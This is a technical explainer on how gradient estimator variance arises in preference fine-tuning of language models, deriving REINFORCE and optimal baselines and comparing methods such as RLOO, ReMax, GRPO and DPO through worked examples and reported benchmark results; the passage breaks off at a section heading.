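# Gradient estimator variance in preference fine-tuning and its effect on learned behavior

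## How a preference score becomes a weight update

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model's weights so that it produces responses that people, or an AI system standing in for them, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a number, and an optimizer changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The optimizer works from a small sample of the responses the model could have written, so each update is a noisy estimate of the intended one. This noise can slow training, but it is less obvious whether it also changes what the model ends up favoring.

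### The policy, the reward model and the objective

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$. It is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, determined by the parameters $\theta$ (the weights). A response is one complete output, which papers also call a rollout, completion or trajectory. The policy generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

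The scores come from a second network, the *reward model*. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$, and fit it to those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

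The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes it. A gap of one point means that labelers choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a reward of 9 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses.

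The policy should earn high rewards without straying too far from where it started. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. In practice developers often fold it into the score, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, do,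 and work with one combined reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio for that one response: the same difference of log-probabilities that the KL term averages over many.

For mathematics or code, an automatic check of the answer, called a *verifiable reward*, can replace the reward model. Lambert notes that many training runs with verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty. Much of the experimental work on gradient noise also uses these rewards. The algebra below doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, but the size of a measured effect may depend on it.

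### The REINFORCE estimator

To improve the policy, the optimizer needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in weight space along which expected reward rises fastest. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Ordinary backpropagation also can't carry a gradient from the score back to the weights, because picking a token and checking for a matching answer are discrete steps that can't be differentiated.

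A short piece of calculus gets around both problems. Fix a prompt and treat the reward as a plain number attached to each response. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y) = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

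The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw a response, assign it a reward, and multiply that reward by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the *score function*, which points in the direction that makes the response more likely. Because the reward is only a multiplier, it doesn't need to be differentiable, and it can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person typing a number.

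Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of rules REINFORCE and proved that the average update points along the true gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, one of which worked on designing stable nuclear reactors.

The combined reward $R$ depends on the weights because it contains $\pi_\theta$, so differentiating it adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ to the gradient. The score function $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero because probabilities sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Software can therefore treat the penalty as a fixed number in the reward without changing the average gradient.

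### Two responses and one logit

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the policy has a single parameter, a logit $\theta$, with $\pi(A) = \sigma(\theta)$. Initially $\theta \approx 2.2$, so A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.1. The reward is 9 for A and 8 for B, and there is no KL penalty.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Score function | Gradient from one sample |
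|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 8 | −0.9 | −7.2 |

The score function is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for A and $-0.9$ for B. Raising the logit therefore makes A slightly more likely in relative terms and B much less likely. Expected reward is $9p + 8(1-p) = 8 + p$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so the true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. The estimator multiplies reward by score, which gives $0.9$ when A is sampled and $-7.2$ when B is sampled. Its average equals the true gradient, $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times (-7.2) = 0.09$.

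But no single-sample estimate is close to 0.09. Nine times in ten the estimate is ten times too large, and the rest of the time it is eighty times too large in magnitude and points toward B, the worse response. B's reward of 8 is positive, so sampling B makes B more likely, and this is corrected over many samples only because A is sampled more often.

The *variance* of an estimator measures how much its values scatter around their average. For one sample here it is $0.9 \times 0.9^2 + 0.1 \times 7.2^2 - 0.09^2 \approx 5.90$, which gives a standard deviation of 2.43, or 27 times the true gradient. Averaging $N$ independent responses divides the variance by $N$, so it takes 729 responses to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the gradient. About 26% of batches of ten contain two or more B's, which gives the batch's average gradient estimate the wrong sign.

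*Bias* is the gap between the estimator's average and the true gradient. REINFORCE has no bias. If an engineer caps every single-sample gradient at a size of 1, the −7.2 becomes −1 and the +0.9 stays the same. The standard deviation falls to 0.57, but the average rises from 0.09 to 0.71, a bias of 0.62. Even a batch of a million responses would average very close to 0.71.

The implementation of the KL penalty can also bias the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of applying the penalty. If a programmer moves the log-ratio from the reward to the training loss and differentiates it there, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but has no systematic effect. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, this version was unstable at several settings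 of $\beta$. A different biased version, used in the popular algorithm GRPO, trained stably. The unbiased version produced the better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Bias therefore doesn't always make training fail, and the harm it does depends on its direction.

The two-response example is a deliberately extreme case. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that variance matters less in practice in RLHF than in older reinforcement learning, because a pretrained policy already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Subtracting a reference number, or *baseline*, from the reward would also considerably reduce the variance in this example.

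### Where the randomness comes from

Williams listed three things that can vary between trials: the input, the network's output, and the reward for that pair. All three can vary in preference fine-tuning, and a complete training run adds at least two more sources of variation.

Prompts and sampled responses are the two that researchers can separate most cleanly. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, considered a batch of $B$ responses, with $m$ responses to each of $B/m$ prompts, and split the covariance of the gradient estimate $\hat g$ (variance, for a quantity with many components) into two parts:

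$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{within}} + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The within-prompt part of the variance comes from variation among responses to the same prompt, and it shrinks as the total number of responses grows. The between-prompt part exists because the average update differs from prompt to prompt, and it shrinks only as the number of distinct prompts grows. For a fixed total number of responses, sampling more per prompt therefore makes the gradient noisier, provided the baseline stays the same. Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, comparing one response to each of $B$ prompts with eight responses to each of $B/8$. Eight responses per prompt consistently gave higher variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts mixed several domains. They used verifiable rewards. The formula also holds for human preferences, but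 the relative size of its two parts could be quite different.

The reward is a third source. People disagree about which response is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports that its authors agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when choosing among four responses. That disagreement goes into the reward model's training data. Once developers freeze the reward model, it gives the same response the same score every time, mistakes included, so during policy training such an error behaves like a bias rather than fresh noise at each step. It shows up as variance only when someone trains several reward models and compares them. By contrast, an AI judge that samples a new verdict for each response adds noise at every step.

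Data order matters because each update changes the policy that generates the next batch of responses, so the same prompts in a different order yield different training data. Initialization matters less than in training from scratch because the policy starts from an existing model. Its randomness enters through newly added components, such as the reward model's scoring layer. A random *seed* can fix all these choices within a run, and runs that differ only in their seeds show the choices' combined effect.

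### One score for many tokens

A real response has hundreds or thousands of tokens and usually one score. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the estimate for one response is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The same $R$ multiplies every term. If a response contains a clear explanation, an odd turn of phrase and one factual slip, and the reward model gives it an 8, all of its tokens get the same multiplier. Working out which parts of a response earned the score is the problem of *credit assignment*, and this estimator makes no attempt at it within a single response. Verifiable rewards usually have the same shape: *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the typical reward as a single number at the end, such as whether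 the final answer is correct. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that one may as well treat the entire response as a single action, since the reward model gives no true score to anything shorter.

The estimate remains unbiased, so a token choice that does not affect the score receives an update of zero on average. In any particular batch, however, the update raises or lowers that token's probability depending on which responses it happened to appear in.

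Longer responses increase the gradient's variance. *COPC* (2026), a paper on training with delayed updates, writes the variance of a response's gradient as the sum of the variances of its tokens' contributions plus twice the sum of their covariances. If every response earned the same reward, the covariances would be zero under plain REINFORCE, but the variance would still grow with each added token. When rewards differ between responses, the multiplier shared by a response's tokens can make their contributions rise and fall together, and the covariances then add to the variance too.

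### Direct preference optimization

Some preference fine-tuning avoids sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has a known best policy, $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula removes the reward model. What remains is a loss on pairs of responses, with $y_w$ the one the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other:

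$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The gradient of *direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other, and does so more strongly when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. In the two-response example, a pair containing A and B initially moves the logit by $\beta/2$ times the step size toward whichever response the labeler chose. The size of this update doesn't depend on how rarely the policy would have written B.

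DPO trains on a fixed dataset of pairs, so its gradients have noise from which pairs land in which minibatch, but none from sampling responses during training. The dataset still reflects randomness in the original responses and labels, which further passes over the same pairs cannot average away. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than methods that sample from the current policy, but that developers still use it widely because it is simple. Online variants of DPO generate new pairs during training, which reintroduces sampling noise.

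### Speed or destination

One can reasonably argue that variance affects only the speed of training. If the gradient estimator is unbiased, its errors average out over many small steps, so a noisy run should reach the same place as a clean one after more samples.

Variance may do more than slow learning, because the policy generates its own training data. In the two-response example with a step size of 0.1, sampling B first lowers the logit by 0.72 and raises the probability of B from 10% to about 19%. The next sample is then almost twice as likely to be B, and another B would push the policy further in the same direction. An early chance sample can therefore change which responses the policy produces later, and so which ones it can learn from. We therefore need to ask separately how much variance slows learning and whether it also changes what the policy has learned by the time training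 stops.

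## How subtracting a baseline reduces variance

The large variance in the two-response example comes mostly from the overall level of the rewards. The rewards for A and B, 9 and 8, differ by only one point, but the estimator multiplies each score function by the full reward. Subtracting a baseline $b$ removes most of that shared level. The estimator then multiplies the score function by the *advantage*, $R - b$, which is positive for responses with rewards above the baseline and negative for those below it.

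### Why the average gradient stays the same

Fix a prompt and write $s(y)$ for the score function $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. If $b$ is the same number whichever response the policy samples, it comes outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,s\big] = \mathbb{E}[R\,s] - b\,\mathbb{E}[s]$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[R\,s]$ is the true gradient. The subtracted term is zero because the score function averages to zero, the same fact that lets software treat the KL penalty as a fixed number:

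$$b\,\mathbb{E}[s] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Even a badly chosen baseline adds no bias, as long as it meets Williams's condition that it be independent of the sampled response, given the prompt and the weights. The baseline can therefore differ between prompts, and even between weights of the network. When a response is generated token by token, the baseline for one token can also depend on all the tokens before it, because that token's score function averages to zero whatever those earlier tokens are.

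The proof fails when the baseline depends on the sampled response, because $b(y)$ can't come outside the average. The subtracted term becomes

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,b(y)\,s(y) = \sum_y b(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

This is the gradient of the average baseline, with each $b(y)$ treated as a fixed number, and it is generally not zero. The optimizer therefore increases expected reward minus expected baseline. In the extreme case where each response's baseline is its own reward, every advantage is zero, so the estimator has no variance and the policy learns nothing.

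Only some algorithms for language models meet the condition. ReMax subtracts the reward of the response the policy produces when it always picks its most likely token, which doesn't depend on the sampled response. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. *OBLR-PO* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) lists both as satisfying the independence assumption, and GRPO, whose group average includes the response's own reward, as violating it.

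### The baseline with the least variance

Since every valid baseline gives the same average gradient, we can choose one purely for its variance. For a gradient with many components, the variance is the sum of the components' variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 (R-b)^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$$

The true gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ doesn't depend on $b$, so only the average on the left of the minus sign matters. Expanding it gives a parabola in $b$:

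$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2R^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2R\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point, and completing the square gives the price of being anywhere else:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(b^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

The optimal baseline is an average reward, with each response weighted by the squared length of its score function. A response with a long score function changes the model's parameters a lot per unit of advantage, so the baseline reduces variance most when it is close to that response's reward.

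In the A/B example, the score function is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The average squared length is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$, and the average of squared length times reward is $0.009 \times 9 + 0.081 \times 8 = 0.729$. Dividing the second average by the first gives $b^* = 8.1$. This is below the expected reward of 8.9 because B, though rare, has nine times A's total weight in the calculation of $b^*$.

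| Baseline | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Gradient from A | Gradient from B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | +0.9 | −7.2 | 5.905 |
| Expected reward, 8.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.01 | +0.81 | 0.0576 |
| Optimal, 8.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |

Subtracting the expected reward removes 99% of the variance, so averaging about 7 responses, instead of 729, brings the standard deviation down to the size of the true gradient. Sampling either response now pushes the logit toward A, which Williams noted happens for any baseline between the two rewards. With the optimal baseline, each sample gives exactly the true gradient of 0.09.

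The variance falls to zero in this small example because a single number has to balance only two outcomes. A single number generally can't do this for a policy with many responses and many weights. When a batch is drawn from many prompts, the noise between prompts also remains under any baseline, because a baseline doesn't change each prompt's average gradient.

A baseline can also increase the variance. The variance is a parabola in the baseline with its minimum at 8.1, so a baseline of 16.2 gives the same variance as no baseline, and any higher baseline gives more.

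Richard Sutton proposed the average reward as a baseline in 1984, on intuitive grounds. In 1992, Williams pointed out that the variance-minimizing baseline differs from the average reward, citing his own earlier report and work by Peter Dayan. Dayan had solved the case of two actions, where the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. For A and B, this gives $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.1$. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Weaver and Tao rederived Dayan's formula and studied delayed rewards. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter gave the general formula for $b^*$ and the squared-distance formula for the excess variance in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They mainly studied a controller acting continuously, whose successive samples depend on one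 another, so they could only bound the variance in that case. The formulas are exact for responses sampled independently from a policy.

### Why the expected reward is usually close enough

Most training methods subtract some estimate of the expected reward. Its distance from the optimum depends on one covariance:

$$b^* - \mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\|s\|^2, R)}{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]}, \qquad \text{excess variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\|s\|^2, R)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]}$$

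If the length of the score function is only weakly related to the reward, the covariance is small and the expected reward is a nearly optimal baseline. Greensmith and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

Subtracting the expected reward also removes the variance that comes from the overall level of the scores, which can be arbitrarily large. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, so it could score two responses 109 and 108 as easily as 9 and 8. Without a baseline, adding those 100 points raises the variance in the example from 5.9 to about 1,052. With the expected reward as the baseline, the variance stays at 0.0576 because the baseline also rises by 100. The remaining variance depends on the differences between the scores, which are often small compared with their overall level.

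Verifiable rewards do have a natural zero, and the expected reward can be a poor baseline for them. Suppose A is correct and earns 1, while B is wrong and earns 0. The true gradient is still 0.09, but the optimal baseline is now 0.1, which is much closer to zero than to the expected reward of 0.9. The variance is 0.0009 with no baseline and 0.0576 with the expected reward subtracted, which is 64 times as much. If the policy instead gets the prompt right only one time in ten, subtracting the expected reward lowers the variance from 0.0729 to 0.0576. This example exaggerates the problem, because with two responses and one logit, the rarer response always has the score function with the larger magnitude. In a response of a thousand tokens, the relationship between correctness and that magnitude could be much weaker.

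Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward is the best constant baseline for a system that runs indefinitely and collects rewards as it goes, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. They are sometimes cited for the claim that it is the optimal baseline in general. The discount factor is a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. When it is close to 1, each action shares the credit for a very long stream of rewards, most of which it hardly affects, so the stream averages out to about the same level whatever the action was. In a three-state test system, the best constant baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average reward at 0.99. For the opposite case, a response that earns a single reward at the end, Weaver and Tao confirmed Dayan's formula.

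### The value function is not the optimal baseline

When the baseline can change from token to token, the usual choice is the value function, which is the expected reward given the prompt and the tokens so far. Keane and Gao (2022) show in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* that the value function, though often called the optimal baseline, is optimal only in special circumstances. For a batch of one action, it is optimal if the score functions of all available actions have the same length. For a softmax policy, the score functions with respect to the logits have the same length only when all tokens are equally likely, which is almost never true of a trained language model. Keane and Gao also expect the condition to hold "hardly ever" in practice.

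Using the value function as the baseline can leave arbitrarily more variance than using the optimal baseline. In one example, a gambler flips a possibly unfair coin twice and wins $1 for two tails, $2 for two heads and $4 for one of each. The optimal baseline, which can change after the first flip, gives zero variance. The value function leaves some variance, and multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough constant makes it arbitrarily large. A value function can still beat the best *constant* baseline because it adapts to what has happened so far, which may explain its reputation.

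In less artificial tests the difference nearly disappeared. Keane and Gao saved twelve policies from training on each of two simulated control tasks, a two-legged walker and a lunar lander, and measured the gradient variance with the policies held fixed. Adding a learned optimal baseline to a standard method that already used a value function brought no significant improvement on the walker (p = 0.30) and a modest one on the lander (p = 0.04). When they used plain REINFORCE, the learned value function gave lower variance than the learned optimal baseline. They attribute this to the optimal baseline being harder to learn, because it is a ratio of two averages that both involve gradient lengths, whereas a value function only has to predict reward. The extra estimation error can outweigh the optimal baseline's theoretical advantage.

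Lower variance didn't reliably speed up learning either. With three actions worth 0, 0.7 and 1, the optimal baseline gave lower variance than the expected reward did, and a separate baseline for each parameter cut it by roughly another factor of ten, but all the versions reached the best action at the same rate. In the coin game, though, the optimal baseline kept the parameters closer to the best solution. These problems are small and none involves a language model, but they make it hard to assume that reducing variance further is worth much. The value function also has a practical advantage as a baseline, because a critic that estimates it can be used for bootstrapping.

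### Weighting responses by length

Language models add a problem of cost. Computing $b^*$ requires the length of each response's gradient separately, and ordinary training software computes only the gradient of the whole batch. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, avoid the calculation with an assumption: the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles to one another, and their lengths all follow the same distribution. The squared length of a response's score function is then proportional to its number of tokens $l$, and for $K$ responses to one prompt the baseline becomes

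$$b = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^K l_i\,R_i}{\sum_{i=1}^K l_i}$$

Suppose three responses of 100 tokens each are correct and earn a reward of 1, and one response of 700 tokens is wrong and earns 0. The ordinary average reward is 0.75, while the length-weighted average is 0.3. Using the length-weighted average as the baseline instead of the ordinary one changes the long response's advantage from −0.75 to −0.3 and each short response's advantage from 0.25 to 0.7.

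One test of the length-weighted baseline used mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Two copies of a model already fine-tuned on long worked solutions were trained, one with the length-weighted baseline and the other with GRPO. Both runs sampled eight responses per problem and updated only on fresh responses. Accuracy on a single attempt was nearly the same. On MATH-500 it was 95.3% with the length-weighted baseline and 95.1% with GRPO, on AIME 2024 it was 68.5% and 68.0%, and on AIME 2025 it was 50.0% and 50.2%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts differed more on AIME 2025, at 85.3% and 81.3%, but on a 30-problem exam that gap is about one problem. The model trained with the length-weighted baseline also stayed closer to its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

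We can't easily attribute these differences to lower variance. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the two runs differ in more than the baseline. Hao and colleagues also report rewards, KL divergence and entropy, but not gradient variance.

### Weighting tokens by accumulated gradient

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found evidence against the assumption about length. Responses with the same number of tokens had widely different estimated squared gradient lengths, and some longer responses had smaller totals than shorter ones in the same group. A long stretch of predictable text can change the weights less than a few words the model was uncertain about.

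Their alternative gives each token position its own baseline. Let $s_j$ be the score function of the token at position $j$, and let $W_t = \sum_{j \le t}\|s_j\|^2$ be the running total of squared lengths. Then

$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_t\,W_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}$$

where $G_t$ is the reward still to come from position $t$ onward. With one reward at the end, $G_t$ is simply that reward at every position, so the baseline changes along the response only because the weights do.

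To avoid a separate gradient calculation for each token, Li and colleagues replace $\|s_j\|^2$ with the squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits, which needs only probabilities the model has already computed:

$$\hat w_j = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_j) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)^2$$

Here $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and all probabilities are at position $j$. If the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the likely one gets a weight of 0.02 and the unlikely one 1.62. This is the same 81-to-1 ratio as between the squared score functions of A and B. For the last layer of the network, the substitution is nearly exact, because that layer's gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by an internal vector of almost constant length. For the other layers, it assumes that gradients pass backward through the network equally well in all directions.

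Despite its name, this baseline is optimal only under further approximations. The exact formula includes the overlap between every pair of tokens' gradients, which takes too much computation. Li and colleagues assume that gradients within a response mostly point in similar directions, whereas Hao and colleagues assumed they were at right angles. Li and colleagues also assume that, from any position onward, all responses to a prompt have about the same total squared gradient length remaining. This fits poorly with their argument for a token-level baseline, which relies on plots of responses that have small totals early on and large ones later. Even under this assumption, their derivation gives a blend of $B_t$ and the ordinary average, but the method keeps only $B_t$.

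The experiments again used mathematics with automatic checking. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on fresh responses in groups of 16, with these results:

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Average of the other responses (RLOO) | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| Length-weighted | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
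| Gradient-weighted, one per prompt | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Gradient-weighted, one per token position | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

The token-level baseline scores highest on all four tests, but the length-weighted baseline is close behind on two of them. The length-weighted baseline also beats the gradient-weighted baseline that uses one number per prompt on three of the tests, which is odd if length is a poor stand-in for gradient size. Each figure is the run's best score at any point in training.

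The larger difference was in stability. Several of the other runs improved for hundreds of steps and then collapsed, with the gradient suddenly growing and accuracy then falling, but the token-level run did not collapse. It also performed about as well with 4 responses per prompt as with 32, which cut the number of generated tokens by 66%, and by 68% in a second set of tests where a 7-billion-parameter model could write and run code. Replacing the gradient weights with length made training collapse early. Hao and colleagues had found length weights stable, possibly because they started from a fine-tuned model, while Li and colleagues started from base models.

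Li and colleagues report lower gradient variance, but their measurement can't independently confirm it. They estimate the variance mainly by summing $\hat w$ over each response, multiplying the sum by the squared advantage, and averaging the results. For one baseline per prompt, the $\hat w$-weighted average reward minimizes this quantity by definition. A baseline built from $\hat w$ would therefore score well on this measure even if $\hat w$ tracked the true gradient badly. The steady size of the actual gradient and the absence of collapse are better evidence of lower variance.

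Neither experiment used a reward model trained on human preferences, so how much either method would help with one is an open question. The answer depends on the covariance between the model's rewards and the norm of the score function. If the model favored long responses, for instance, and long responses had score functions with larger norms, the optimal baseline would be above the expected reward.

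Both methods are also biased in practice, because they compute the baseline from the same responses they use for the update. In the example with lengths of 100 and 700, the long response supplies 70% of the weight in its own baseline, so its advantage is only 30% of what it would be against a baseline computed from the other three. Each short response supplies 10% and keeps 90% of its advantage. The bias therefore shrinks updates most for responses with large weights. Li and colleagues call it negligible because it falls in proportion to $1/N$ for a group of $N$ responses, but it is largest in the small groups where their method saves the most computation.

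## Baselines computed from a group of responses

The expected reward is usually a good baseline, but it has to be estimated because it differs between prompts and changes with every update. The most common solution is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. The plain average of a group is a special case in that it can include a response's own reward with almost no harm. The bias in group methods comes from other steps, one of which visibly affects how models write.

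### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 10, 7, 4 and 1.

With leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

The best response has a baseline of $(7+4+1)/3 = 4$ and an advantage of 6. The worst has a baseline of 7 and an advantage of −6. Ahmadian and colleagues, who brought RLOO to training on human preferences, point out that every response contributes its own update and also forms part of the baseline for the others. They found this baseline much more effective than a moving average of all past rewards, which is the same for easy and hard prompts.

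ReMax needs only one sampled response $y$ per prompt. With $\bar y$ for the greedy response, the one made of the policy's most likely tokens, the advantage is

$$A^{\text{ReMax}} = R(x,y) - R(x,\bar y)$$

If the greedy response scores 8, the four responses would have advantages of 2, −1, −4 and −7.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as a way to do without a critic. With $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage is

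$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a correction to GRPO called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so $A_i = R_i - \bar R$.

| Method | Baseline | Reward 10 | Reward 7 | Reward 4 | Reward 1 |
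|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | Greedy response, 8 | +2 | −1 | −4 | −7 |
| RLOO | Average of the other three | +6 | +2 | −2 | −6 |
| Dr. GRPO | Average of all four, 5.5 | +4.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| GRPO | Average of all four, then divided by 3.35 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

### How good the greedy baseline is

ReMax estimates the expected reward from the greedy response alone, which is unrepresentative. In the example with responses A and B, where A has probability 0.9, the greedy response is A and the baseline is 9. The variance is then 0.0729, not far above the 0.0576 obtained with the expected reward as the baseline, so ReMax removes nearly all the noise that comes from the level of the scores.

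Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, conjecture that the greedy baseline lowers variance in general, but they prove it only for a response of one token chosen from two, when the better token has a probability of at most one half. The conjecture fails when token A has a probability of 0.9 and earns 1, and token B earns 0. The greedy baseline is then 1, and the variance is 0.0729, compared with 0.0009 without a baseline.

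Generating the extra response takes time, and the policy never trains on it. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human preference data, generating both responses took 9.3 seconds per step and backpropagation took 10.9 seconds. They consider the added time minor, which is reasonable for chat responses of a few hundred tokens but less so for long worked solutions.

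### Including a response's own reward

To see what GRPO's breach of the independence condition does, write $m_i$ for the average of the other $G-1$ rewards. Then $\bar R = \frac{1}{G}R_i + \frac{G-1}{G}m_i$, and

$$R_i - \bar R = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)(R_i - m_i)$$

The right-hand side is RLOO's advantage times a constant. In the table, each Dr. GRPO advantage is exactly three quarters of the RLOO one. Averaging over samples, with $s_i$ for the score function of response $i$,

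$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-\bar R)\,s_i\big] = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i - m_i)\,s_i\big] = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla_\theta J$$

The last step holds because $m_i$ is independent of response $i$, so $\mathbb{E}[m_i s_i] = 0$. The expected gradient points in the right direction but is scaled by $1-1/G$, which is 0.75 for four responses and 0.875 for eight. The noise is scaled by the same factor, so multiplying the learning rate by $G/(G-1)$ makes the two methods identical in every batch. Liu and colleagues also give this identity.

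The factor matters in two situations. When group sizes differ between prompts, prompts with smaller groups get less weight. The factor is 0.5 for a prompt with two responses and 0.94 for one with sixteen. When the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the factor shrinks only the reward term, so with groups of four the penalty becomes a third heavier relative to the reward term.

### Group size and variance

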